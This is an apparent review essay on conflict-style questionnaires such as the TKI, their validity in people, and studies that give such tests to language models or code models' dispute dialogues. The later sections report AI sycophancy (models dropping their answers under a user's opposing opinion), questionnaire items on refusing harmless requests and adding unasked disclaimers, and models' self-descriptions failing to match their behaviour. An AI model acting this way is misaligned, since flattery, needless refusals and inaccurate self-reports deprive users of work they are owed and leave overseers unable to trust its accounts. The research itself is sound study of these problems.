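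Other studies found a stronger link, mostly where the behaviour was closer to what the questionnaire asked about. In *Predicting conflict acts using behavior and style measures*, Davis, Schoenfeld and Flores (2018) asked college students, and one friend of each, to fill in two questionnaires about the student, one measuring style and the other focused on behaviour. The students and friends also reported which conflict actions had occurred over a 60-day period. Both questionnaires were significantly related to the actions, but the behaviour-focused one had the stronger effect once the overlap between them was removed. Davis and colleagues warn that the reports relied on memory. If the same person fills in the questionnaire and recalls the actions, a general impression of the student, for example as a hothead, would also colour both.

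*Generalized conflict styles as predictors of specific conflict responses* (Hall, 1977) tested whether TKI scores predict how people say they would act in a conflict. After taking the TKI, each participant read one of four scenarios, in which the issue was either important or unimportant and the other person was either a peer or a superior, and wrote what they would probably do. Hall coded the answers into six categories. TKI scores were significantly related to three of the six categories: competition, accommodation and aggression. They did not predict who would give an avoiding or a collaborating answer.

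Even the positive results are hard to interpret. Competitive answers were related to the competing and accommodating scores in one analysis, but to the compromising and collaborating scores in another. The fixed total of 30 probably contributes to this inconsistency. Because any four of a respondent's scores determine the fifth, a regression can't cleanly separate the effect of one style from the effects of the others.

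Teammates' judgments are a harder test than imagined behaviour because they come from somebody else. In *Measuring Conflict Management Styles*, the business students were teammates in a simulation game. Their self-ratings and their teammates' ratings of them agreed better on competing and avoiding with the TKI, and better on collaborating and compromising with the ROCI-II. The choice of questionnaire therefore affects which styles a researcher can measure well.

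The most encouraging result came from a negotiation study with the DUTCH questionnaire. Negotiators' accounts of their own problem solving, forcing and yielding agreed substantially with those of their opponents and of observers, but their accounts of avoiding did not. An opponent can see an insult or a concession more easily than a decision to leave a subject alone. Agreement was also easier to reach because the opponents and observers were judging a single negotiation rather than a habit that shows up over a year.

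### Flattering answers

Scores differ from behaviour partly because people answer according to how they like to see themselves. The TKI's matched pairs largely remove this bias from group averages, but not from individual scores.

It is less clear how much of what remains is bias. Kilmann and Thomas used two scales to pick out people who describe themselves favourably, but the scales had a correlation of only 0.21, so they probably measured different things. One may partly have measured self-regard. Confident people may really collaborate more and avoid less, in which case some of what looks like bias is accurate. A questionnaire alone can't distinguish bias from accurate self-description, because both would produce the same answers.

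Kilmann later made a stronger claim for the matched pairs, that respondents "have little choice but to indicate how they actually behave". That doesn't follow, because matching the statements for social desirability removes only one reason for preferring one of them. Respondents may still choose the statement that fits their self-image or how they behaved in a recent argument.

Bias can also create false findings. People who think well of themselves tend to rate themselves highly on every desirable quality, so a study that correlates one self-rating with another may pick up only that tendency. Most management research in the 1970s was exposed to this problem. Thomas and Kilmann (1975) found that 89% of the 55 empirical studies in the *Academy of Management Journal* between September 1973 and June 1974 used questionnaire data.

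### The other party, and several styles at once

Much of what a person does in a conflict is a response to the other side. In *The behavioral context of strategic choice in negotiation*, Rhoades and Carnevale (1999) gave undergraduates conflict scenarios that varied the student's concern for self, their concern for the other party, and the other party's behaviour. The dual-concern model predicted responses well when the other party behaved as the student's own motives called for. But across most conditions, the simpler rule that people match the other side's behaviour predicted responses better. Rhoades and Carnevale suggest that combining the two may give the best predictions.

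Negotiators don't always match their counterpart's behaviour. In a review of negotiation research, De Dreu (2014) describes an experiment by Diekmann, Tenbrunsel and Galinsky in which negotiators who expected a competitive counterpart set lower limits and opened with milder claims. Their counterparts then demanded more. According to the Program on Negotiation, G. Richard Shell says that negotiators tend to assume others share their own style, so a competitive negotiator may take openness for naivety or deceit and exploit it. The cooperative negotiator then feels betrayed and reacts with anger or withdraws. An observer who saw only the end of that negotiation would probably misjudge the cooperative negotiator's style.

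In Hall's scenarios, neither the other person's rank nor the importance of the issue had a significant effect, which is a reason not to attribute everything to the situation. But reading that somebody is your boss is a weak substitute for having one, and a bigger difference in rank or importance might well have had an effect.

People also use several styles within one conflict. Kilmann denies this, but Van de Vliert concluded from his reanalysis that a style is better understood as a broad pattern of tendencies than as a single one. *Substantive and Relational Effectiveness of Organizational Conflict Behavior* tested a theory of "conglomerated" conflict behaviour, which holds that people combine several kinds of behaviour and that the effects have to be studied together. Independent observers watched 103 Dutch nurse managers handle the same standardised conflict and recorded seven kinds of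 behaviour. Controlling the process mattered most for the substance of the outcome, while problem solving, confronting and forcing mattered most for the relationship. The TKI would assign problem solving and forcing to different styles and, in three of its pairs, make the manager choose between them.

Collaborating can be a mixture of competing and accommodating. In the food-and-firewood task, if A log-rolls by insisting on all the food and giving up all the firewood, A competes on food and accommodates on firewood. Only the whole deal, worth 12 points to each side, shows that A is collaborating. Anyone who labels the negotiation one message at a time may never label A as collaborating.

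### Concerns that an experimenter sets

None of this refutes the dual-concern model, which is a theory of what people do given their concerns at the time. Experimenters test it by changing those concerns and observing how people behave. According to De Dreu, concern for self is higher when negotiators have more ambitious goals or a better alternative to the deal. Concern for the other side is higher when negotiators expect to deal with it again, empathise with it, or see it as part of their own group.

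*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combined 28 studies to compare the dual-concern model with an older theory by the psychologist Morton Deutsch. In Deutsch's theory, a cooperative motive leads to cooperative behaviour and so to better joint results. In the dual-concern model, it does so only if negotiators also resist yielding, that is, hold on to their own goals. The studies compared prosocial negotiators, who wanted a good result for both sides, with egoistic ones, who wanted a good result for themselves.

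Prosocial negotiators contended less, did more problem solving and achieved higher joint value, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown. The food-and-firewood task illustrates why. If A and B both want to be kind and neither minds giving things up, they may each settle for two packages of food and two of firewood, and score 8 points apiece. If A is just as kind but won't give up the food, A has a reason to look for the trade that gives each of them 12.

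The "unknown" group, where nobody had established how firmly the negotiators held to their goals, is the weak point in the evidence. A prosocial motive helped in those studies, which Deutsch would also have predicted. The results fit the dual-concern model if we make the extra but plausible assumption that most people resist yielding unless something discourages them. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon also found that the results varied with how studies recruited participants, whether they were published, and how they treated pairs who failed to agree.

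The theory can therefore be correct even if the questionnaire predicts behaviour poorly. Suppose that Ana, who wanted quiet from her trumpet-playing housemate, usually has a moderate concern for herself. Before one dispute she is offered a cheap flat, which raises her concern for herself. Before another she learns that her housemate has an audition, which raises her concern for him. The model may predict her behaviour correctly both times, but her TKI score is the same on both days, so the prediction based on it is probably wrong for at least one of the disputes.

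People do differ in lasting ways. De Dreu cites evidence that people with prosocial value orientations concede more, and that agreeable people are readier to concede. But value orientation is usually tested by having people divide points with a stranger, which is already a small piece of behaviour. *A Test of the Motivations Underlying Choice of Conflict Strategies* found that the thoughts people associated with their choice of strategy explained up to 41% of the variance, a much closer fit than Kabanoff found between TKI scores and outside ratings. Telling an AI agent to care about the other side is much more like the experimenters' manipulations than like a TKI score, and the evidence from people supports the manipulations more strongly.

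### The TKI as a teaching aid

The TKI's defenders can reply that prediction was never its main use. The Myers-Briggs Company's *TKI Author Insights*, in which Kilmann reflects on forty years with the test, presents it as a way for people to notice which modes they use too much or too little, so that they can choose the mode that suits the situation. Shell also holds that no style is ideal. Accommodators are often good at building relationships but may give a relationship more weight than the negotiation warrants, which makes them vulnerable to competitive counterparts.

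If a skilled person changes style with the situation, this defence is a good answer to the criticism that a score doesn't predict how someone handles a single conflict. But the score should then describe the person's average over many conflicts, and Kabanoff's raters were judging a whole year of behaviour. The advice also depends on the score being roughly right. Advising a manager to compete less will push him in the wrong direction if his colleagues see him giving way in most meetings. A workshop may still be useful if it gets people talking about their disputes, and it could do that with an inaccurate test.

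Another way to assess people is to give them conflicts to solve. *Interactive video assessment of conflict resolution skills* (1998) reports on a computer test of this kind, which 347 supervisors took. Their scores were significantly related to how well their managers thought they handled conflict on the job, and unrelated to two measures of cognitive ability. A section of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test describes 20 workplace conflicts and offers five reactions to each, one for each of the five styles. Test-takers earn a point for choosing the reaction that experts consider best for that situation. Each style is the best answer four times, so someone who always collaborates scores only 4 out of 20.

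The same answers can also be scored by style, as in a questionnaire. Scoring 1,104 people this way produced recognisable groups of compromisers, collaborators, avoiders and accommodators, and a fifth group that mixed the more assertive styles. The groups differed little in personality. People with higher cognitive ability gave more correct answers, contrary to the result for the supervisors. People taking these tests still pick from a list, with nothing at stake and no opponent responding, and a person who recognises the right reaction may not manage it in an actual quarrel.

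## What language models say when asked about their own conflict style

Nobody appears to have published a study that gives the TKI, the ROCI-II or the DUTCH to a language model and reports its scores, so the evidence on models' self-reported conflict styles is indirect. In *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026), most of the solutions that models wrote to value dilemmas counted as collaborating, but the models were solving other people's dilemmas, not describing themselves. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires on subjects such as personality, moral judgment and social dominance, but none on conflict.

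Research on personality traits in models is still relevant, because those traits overlap with conflict styles. Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), which compares people and models in dispute resolution, cites several studies of how these traits relate to conflict styles in people. Agreeableness is the closest of the five to concern for others. If a model's answers about its agreeableness don't predict whether it gives way, its answers about accommodating probably won't either.

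### Steady answers, weak predictions

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave six models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They collected 27 answers to each item, varying the instructions and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their answers also varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation.

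Han and colleagues then tested whether the answers of 12 tuned models predicted their behaviour on tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. The sycophancy task is the closest to a conflict. The model answered a moral dilemma with no objectively right answer, then received the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer counted as sycophancy and would look like accommodating in a dispute.

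About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with roughly 5% expected by chance, so the answers were probably related to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction expected from studies of people, close to the 50% that chance would give. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. When Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, the agreeableness scores rose sharply, but sycophancy did not change detectably.

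An obvious weakness of these results is that the Big Five describe people. A model might describe itself accurately in terms that suit it and still do badly on a questionnaire about human personality. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, dealt with this by writing 300 items about known model behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He put each item to 25 models 30 times, in a new conversation each time. The answers fell into five clusters, which he called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire's internal consistency was excellent by the usual standards, with an alpha of at least 0.93 on every cluster, compared with an average of 0.60 for the TKI in people.

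He then sampled the models' behaviour. Each model responded five times to 20 ordinary user requests, giving 2,500 responses in total, and 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five qualities. The correlation between a model's self-report and its human ratings, averaged across the five qualities, was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. At that correlation, if two models are picked at random, the one that describes itself as bolder, for example, is also rated bolder by people about 53% of the time.

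Noise in the ratings alone can't explain these low correlations, since Contreras estimates that a good questionnaire could still have reached between 0.55 and 0.78. The human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had a higher correlation, 0.40, but that figure is also uncertain because the sample included only 25 models. Contreras estimates that confirming it would take about 50.

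Each quality had some items that asked for agreement with a statement and some that described a situation and offered four responses. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07), so a model might come out as a collaborator on the TKI and as something else on a test built from workplace scenarios. Contreras also had three language models rate all 2,500 samples, and they agreed fairly well with the human raters. On responsiveness, however, self-report correlated 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and only 0.18 with people's, so a researcher who had checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that it worked. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive, because it rests on a single test that only just reached significance.

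### Priming or a shared cause

Suppose that a researcher gives a model the TKI and then, in the same conversation, has it bargain as A over the food and firewood. The model picks most of the competing statements and then demands the 14-to-6 division. The answers and the demand may have a shared cause, such as a tendency from training or a line in the instructions. The answers could also have primed the demand, because they are still part of the text that the model continues, and a conversation in which A has just claimed to do everything to win tends to continue with a hard demand. Running the negotiation in a new conversation without the questionnaire would remove the priming but leave any shared cause in place.

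Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, used this difference to find out when self-report does predict behaviour. Most of them had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, and they thought its tests might have been too hard. The Big Five traits are meant to hold across all situations, and even in people they rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific action. The new study added a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform it in that particular setting. One item reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions measured this way correlate at about 0.47 with behaviour.

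Kocielnik and colleagues ran 11 models on four tasks, either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a separate one with matching settings. They calculated the correlations within each model, across 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire version, then averaged them across models. The table also shows how closely the answers and the behaviour in one arrangement matched those in the other.

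| Task | Self-report with behaviour, same conversation | Self-report with behaviour, separate conversations | Match between arrangements: answers | Match between arrangements: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation of 0.47 between models' answers and their behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was removed from the conversation, mostly because the behaviour changed. Each questionnaire came in two opposite versions, such as one about using independent judgment and one about deferring when uncertain, and the models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just rated. The correlation was therefore largely a product of the questionnaire. For honesty, most of the link remained, which suggests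 a shared cause. The negative link for implicit bias also remained, with models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes giving more stereotyped responses.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between their questionnaire answers and their behaviour across separate conversations. The correlation for one of the Qwen models fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The Big Five questionnaire predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. Only three of its 88 correlations were significant, and two of those had the wrong sign. Giving the models character descriptions made their answers more consistent between conversations in three quarters of cases, but it didn't restore the link to behaviour for any model that had lost it.

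The TKI has the drawbacks of both questionnaires. Its statements are as broad as those of the Big Five, and because each pair contrasts two ways of handling a conflict, the test would leave 30 short statements of bargaining policy in the conversation. An item such as "When I divide these packages with B, I intend to ask for more than half" would be closer to the ones that worked. Similarly, a questionnaire about behaviour predicted students' conflict actions better than one about style.

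Neither study included a bargaining task, and a negotiation lasts many turns, with the other side's offers becoming part of the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues warn against extending their results to other kinds of behaviour. The findings on sycophancy are still a discouraging precedent, because giving way under social pressure is part of what negotiation researchers want to predict.

The two 2026 studies also seem to disagree about whether self-report can help in choosing a model. Kocielnik and colleagues say it can, because differences between models in self-report correspond to differences in behaviour. Contreras tested almost the same claim and found very little support for it. His evidence is more direct, because his study was designed to compare models and included more than twice as many, but he measured different qualities. A company choosing the less aggressive of two models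 for purchasing needs a comparison between models, while a company that wants to know whether new instructions have made its existing model more aggressive needs a comparison within that model.

### What forced choice adds and what it costs

Contreras used rating scales, and he suggests that forced-choice questions might help show whether the gap comes from the format. According to the earlier work he reviews, language models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite, by as much as 1.5 scale points. The TKI's forced-choice format prevents this because a model has to reject one statement in each pair.

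The TKI's other protection, against flattering answers, may not carry over to language models. It rests on what graduate students in the 1970s found desirable, and instruction tuning may have given models a different sense of what sounds good. Most of the models that Shao and colleagues tested scored high on prosocial qualities and low on dominance, so models may almost never choose a competing statement over its partner, even if the students found the two equally desirable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to redo the matching. It had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each of 100 personality statements would be in an adult, from 1 to 9, repeated this 30 times, and matched the statements by their average ratings. For the TKI, it might be better to ask how desirable each statement would be in an AI assistant.

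A forced-choice questionnaire gives a profile even to a respondent with no preferences. Suppose a model picks at random in every pair. Each style appears in 12 pairs, so its score has an average of 12 × 0.5 = 6 and a standard deviation of √(12 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.7. On average, the gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores is about 4.5 points, and about 35% of the time at least one style scores 9 or more. The invented respondent in the opening section, who looked like a collaborator with a score of 9, could easily have been guessing.

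A model that always picks the option labelled A is worse, because its profile looks just as definite but comes out the same every time, determined only by the answer key. UNLV's classroom version of the test, the *Thomas Kilmann Instrument*, has 20 pairs, with each style appearing in eight. It includes its scoring sheet, so anyone can work out the profiles.

| | Competing | Collaborating | Compromising | Avoiding | Accommodating |
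|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Always B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Guessing, on average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A model that always picked A would seem to combine collaborating with avoiding, which are at opposite corners of the grid. If a small change in the instructions made it always pick B, it would seem to combine competing with compromising. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but a milder bias towards one position would push the scores in the same direction.

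Forced choice also makes unanswered items more of a problem. Even after retries, the models that Shao and colleagues tested gave no valid answer to 13% of items, and DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to answer 45% of the English ones. At 13%, a model would leave four of the TKI's 30 pairs blank, so its scores would add up to 26 instead of 30. Researchers who study people can drop a few respondents. *Emotional–Social Intelligence Profiles and Adaptive Professional Functioning Among Teachers*, which used the TKI, excluded 43 of 585 cases because their scores did not add up to 30. Applying the same rule to a study of nine models could remove most of the sample.

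### How to give the TKI to a model

Anyone giving the questionnaire to a model should start by presenting every pair in both orders. A model that always picks A then chooses each statement half of the time, so every style averages 6 out of 12 and the false profile disappears. Comparing the two orders also shows how strong the position bias is. If a model picks the competing statement 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its preference for that statement is about 60%, and position shifts that by about 20 percentage points either way.

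Swapping the options doesn't control for the effects of wording. In the earlier work that Contreras reviews, paraphrasing the prompt sometimes reversed a model's profile. The researcher should therefore write at least two more versions of each statement and check that the new pairs are still matched for desirability, because a paraphrase can easily make competing sound nastier than the original.

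Sampling each version many times separates a weak preference from a strong one. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, however strong its preference. At a higher temperature, the share of times it picks a statement measures how strongly it prefers that statement. Giving the full questionnaire 30 times would reduce the standard deviation of a random guesser's average score from 1.7 to about 0.3, so a model that still averaged 9 on collaborating would clearly not be guessing. Some developers also publish the probability of each possible answer. For the seven models where Contreras could compare these probabilities with the sampled shares, the two agreed almost perfectly. With 30 pairs, two orders, three wordings and 30 samples, the test takes 5,400 short answers per model.

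Each answer should come from a new conversation, partly because a model may otherwise try to be consistent with its earlier choices. Contreras also cites a study in which models' answers became more socially desirable as they worked through more items, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. People can't answer each item without remembering the earlier ones, so a model's scores aren't strictly comparable with human norms. Kilmann Diagnostics, Ralph Kilmann's company, says one set of norms is enough because scores hardly differ between demographic groups. The norms still need care with models, because the language of the test matters. Shao and colleagues found that switching between Chinese and English changed the shape of a model's profile, though each model remained recognisable.

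Memorisation needs a separate check, because the UNLV copy of the TKI is on the open web with its scoring sheet, and models have probably seen the items and the styles they stand for. The researcher can give a model the first half of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or show it single statements and ask which test and style they belong to. A model that recognises the test may still answer as it would have otherwise, so the researcher can also write new statements for the same five styles and see whether the profile changes.

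A researcher comparing the scores with negotiations should run the negotiations in conversations that have never contained the questionnaire, and could usefully run a second set that begins with it. If the offers in the two sets differ, the questionnaire is changing the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Counted offers are a better measure than an LLM judge's opinion of the transcript, given what Contreras found about LLM judges and self-report.

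In the analysis, one model counts as one respondent however many times it takes the test. A thousand runs of a single model describe that model precisely, but they can't show whether models that score higher on competing also bargain harder. To deal with the TKI's fixed total, the study of teachers replaced zeros with 0.5, divided each of a person's five scores by their geometric mean and took the logarithm. For the invented respondent in the opening section, whose scores were 5, 9, 7, 3 and 6, the geometric mean is 5.6 and the transformed score for collaborating is 0.47. The transformed scores show how strong each style is relative to the respondent's other styles, but they can't recover how strongly a model leans towards competing in absolute terms.

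### Whether a model needs a self to report on

One may object that this care is wasted on a model, which has no self to describe and no past disagreements to remember. Shao and colleagues point out that personality scales presuppose a body, a life story and feelings, none of which a language model has in the same sense. The models they tested left items unanswered most often on qualities such as extraversion and emotional stability, and rarely on dominance and moral disengagement. That is roughly what one would expect if training led the models to treat some questions as not applicable to an AI, though the totals also include refusals and badly formatted answers.

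The usual defence of these self-reports is that they can predict behaviour even if they don't reflect self-knowledge. An insurer can forecast claims from a questionnaire without believing that the applicants know themselves well. Contreras takes a similar view. He worded his items as observable tendencies ("I tend to" rather than "I feel") and says the scores shouldn't be read as evidence of inner states. Fewer than 0.1% of each model's responses were refusals.

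This reply lets a researcher set aside whether a model has a self, but it justifies the questionnaire only if the answers predict behaviour. In the tests by Kocielnik and colleagues, models' answers predicted behaviour only when the questions named the task and, for sycophancy, only while the questionnaire was still in the conversation. Until someone compares a model's TKI scores with its offers in separate conversations, the scores show only which statements it chooses.

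## Sorting what models write into the five styles

A researcher who doesn't trust a model's answers about itself can instead label the text the model writes. A coder, either a person or an LLM judge, reads the text and decides which of the five styles it fits. The result depends on the coder and on how closely the text resembles a negotiation.

### Dilemmas from Indonesian news

*Pancasila-Dilemmas* applies the TKI's labels directly to models' writing. Pancasila, Indonesia's founding ideology, has five principles: religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice. The researchers used GPT-4o to find news stories from 2024 that involved a conflict between these principles. GPT-4o then turned each story into a short scenario, a question that puts the reader in the decision-maker's position, and four possible answers. After proofreading, 1,834 questions remained, and 185 Indonesians answered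 them, five to each question.

GPT-4o-mini labelled each of the four answers with one of five styles. Its instructions described competing as enforcing strict rules, accommodating as putting empathy first, avoiding as bypassing the conflict, collaborating as seeking a solution in which everybody wins, and compromising as finding the middle ground. In 92.3% of the questions, each answer had a different style, so people were choosing among four styles.

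The researchers removed the four options so that the models had to write their own answers, told each model to respond as an Indonesian citizen who practises Pancasila, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers into the five styles. Collaborating was the most common style for both people and models, but people's choices were spread fairly evenly over all five. Most models collaborated far more than people did, often in over 75% of their answers, and GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max did so most. Two models with extra training on text from the region, SeaLLMs-v3-7B and Sahabat-AI, came closer to people because they wrote more avoiding and competing answers.

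Some of this gap probably comes from the format. Each question had four answers for five styles, so at least one style was always missing, and people could collaborate only when GPT-4o had written a collaborating answer. Models that wrote freely could use any style. If the styles were equally common among the options, someone picking at random would have ended up with 20% in each.

The models' answers were closer to people's on the multiple-choice version. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.4 picked the most popular answer 71% of the time. On average, its answer matched the choice of 50% of the people who answered the question. Guessing would match 25%, and always choosing the most popular answer would match 62%. A model that collaborated whenever it could would be unlikely to match people this often if people's choices were as varied as the style counts suggest. Sorting the models' multiple-choice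 answers by style would show how much of the gap between models and people remains in this format.

The even spread among people also comes from pooling 185 individuals, each of whom saw about 50 questions. The total could look balanced even if some of them nearly always competed and others nearly always avoided. The fair comparison for a model is with one person's answers.

The instruction may have pushed the models towards collaborating too. Under Pancasila, democracy means deliberating until people reach consensus, and the researchers define it that way in one of their prompts. Telling a model to act on unity and democracy is therefore close to telling it to collaborate.

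### What a collaborating label says about bargaining

The grid of styles applies only to someone with concerns of their own, and many dilemmas have no such person. Suppose a model is asked what a mayor should do about street traders who block a road. It is unclear what the mayor personally stands to gain, and a mayor who enforces the rules isn't competing in Thomas and Kilmann's sense, because the rules aren't a private interest. GPT-4o-mini would still label an answer that recommends enforcement as competing.

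An answer that proposes talks with the traders and a new site that suits everyone would count as collaborating. The model gives up nothing by writing it, because it doesn't have to say where the site is and no trader can reject it. In the food-and-firewood task, the equivalent is a message in which A hopes for a division that works for both sides. A could attach that message to a demand for 14 points to 6, an even split of 8 to 8, or the trade that gives each side 12. Only the trade is collaborating, and it requires A to give up the firewood.

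A collaborating label on advice is therefore good evidence of what a model recommends to people who ask how to handle a quarrel, but weak evidence of what it would offer with points at stake. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of models' advice on personal relationships, has the model write an open answer and also choose between confronting the other person, disengaging and redirecting the situation. It analyses that choice separately from the wording of the advice. A negotiation study could likewise record a model's offer separately from the style of the message around it.

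### A refund dispute, coded turn by turn

Conversations in which two sides disagree are closer to bargaining. In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) collected role-played disputes from 4,061 people in more than 75 countries. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived, while the seller insists the listing was accurate and all sales are final. Each has posted a nasty review of the other. They can settle the refund, the reviews and the apologies, or walk away. Each person first divided 100 points among these issues, and those points determined their bonus.

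Hale and colleagues distinguish such disputes from deal-making. People making a deal can usually find another partner, whereas disputants are already tied to each other by something that went wrong. Anger tends to win concessions in deal-making but provoke escalation in disputes. A style coded in the jersey dispute may therefore not appear when the same model buys office chairs.

Two studies by largely the same researchers had models act out the jersey dispute. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) ran 250 disputes with each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* ran 500 with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both compared the results with 248 disputes between people whose Big Five scores were known. In each simulated dispute, the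 same model played buyer and seller, and each side received a personality written as 15 adjectives. The researchers drew the personalities to match the distribution among the people. They gave the agents no conflict style, unlike the agents in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), which receive a TKI style.

GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 then labelled every statement using the interests-rights-power scheme, which William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg introduced in their 1988 book *Getting Disputes Resolved*. The table lists the scheme's labels beside the closest conflict styles.

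| Group | Label | Closest style | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Interests, positive expectations | Collaborating | Whether the talk leads to a trade |
| Cooperative | Proposal | Collaborating, compromising or competing | Who would gain from it |
| Cooperative | Concession | Accommodating or compromising | Whether the speaker gets something back |
| Competitive | Rights (rules, norms, fairness) | Competing | Whether the offers are tough too |
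| Competitive | Power (threats, accusations) | Competing | Whether the offers are tough too |
| Neutral | Facts, procedure | None | |
| Residual | Anything else, such as thanks | None | |

The scheme can't separate compromising from collaborating, since suggesting half past nine and suggesting morning practice both count as proposals. It also has no label for avoiding. A message that changes the subject may be labelled as facts or given the residual label, and the researchers count walking away as an outcome, separately from the labels.

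It adds the order of events. Suppose Ana tells Ben that she needs to sleep by nine (interests), and he replies that the lease allows music until ten (rights). She threatens to complain to the landlord (power), and he suggests half past nine (proposal). The February study defines escalation as a competitive reply to a turn that wasn't competitive, and de-escalation as a non-competitive reply to a competitive turn. Ben had one opportunity to escalate and one to de-escalate, and he took both. Ana answered his competitive turn with one of her own, which the study counts as competitive reciprocity. Under the five styles, Ben would be classed as partly competing and partly compromising, which wouldn't show that he was both the first to escalate and the first to back down.

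A dispute can also change character as it goes on. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) reproduces a KODIS conversation that starts with interests, moves to appeals to moral norms, and ends in threats and no deal. A single style label would be wrong for most of that conversation.

### How the models' disputes differed from people's

People relied most on statements of fact. They made most of these early and turned to interests, proposals and concessions later. Models made more proposals than people did, and conceded earlier and more often. GPT-4o mini escalated more readily than people, while Claude mostly de-escalated.

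The instructions partly explain this. The February study's prompt required models to negotiate over at least three issues and, whenever they rejected an offer, to propose a trade-off with at least one compromise or concession. Any model that followed these instructions would make many proposals and concessions, whatever its own tendencies.

Kwon and colleagues measured the distance between the mixes of labels in two disputes on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two disputes between people were on average 0.127 apart. The gap in the table shows how much a model differs from people. It is the difference between 0.127 and the average distance from a model's dispute to a human one.

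| | Gap in the mix of labels | Disputes ending in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.018 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.102 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.103 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.125 | 18% |

Claude's mix of labels was the closest to people's, yet none of its disputes ended in a walk-away. Gemini's and GPT-4.1's mixes were equally far from people's, but Gemini's agents walked away more than twice as often. The share of each label is therefore a poor predictor of how a dispute ends.

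Tone is an even worse guide. Claude expressed more anger in its disputes than any other model, and much more than people did. Its use of words associated with interests, rights and power was also the furthest from people's. A coder who judged by vocabulary or anger would have ranked Claude the least human-like model, although its strategy was the most human-like.

### Personality in people and in models

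The February study also tested whether the Big Five traits of a speaker and their partner predicted the speaker's payoff, whether they accepted an offer, whether they stayed, and six measures of strategy based on the labels.

People and models differed most on agreeableness. In people, it predicted none of the nine, but in all three models, more agreeable agents earned less. More agreeable agents also escalated less on GPT-4o mini and Claude, and met cooperation with cooperation more often on GPT-4o mini and Gemini. The results for extraversion overlapped somewhat. People used a larger share of competitive statements when they or their partner was extraverted, and so did GPT-4o mini and Gemini.

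Neurotic people accepted fewer offers, and their partners accepted more. The paper calls neuroticism the strongest predictor of strategic outcomes in people because of these two results, but they are really one finding, since when one side accepts, the other doesn't. Neuroticism predicted none of the six strategy measures in people, though a finer breakdown showed that people made fewer proposals and more concessions to neurotic partners.

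The models' agreeable agents behave much as agreeable people do, according to questionnaire research. The paper cites Wood and Bell (2008), who found that agreeable people tend to collaborate or accommodate on the Thomas-Kilmann model. A plausible explanation is that models have learned from text how an agreeable person is supposed to act and perform that description, while real agreeable people with a bonus at stake are less predictable. In earlier tests by Han and colleagues, an instruction to be agreeable didn't change sycophancy, so the effect doesn't extend to every task.

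The evidence on people is weak, however. With ten traits (five for each side) and nine measures, the study ran 90 tests on the human data, so four or five should look significant by chance. Seven did, compared with 18 for GPT-4o mini and 11 for Gemini. The safer conclusion is that traits predicted a good deal in those two models and little in people, rather than that people have a distinct pattern the models fail to copy. The human estimates are also imprecise. The estimated effect of agreeableness on payoff was +0.69 points, with a standard error of about 1.7. If the trait scales are comparable, that rules out an effect as large as GPT-4o mini's (−4.4) but narrowly fails to rule out one as large as Claude's (−2.5).

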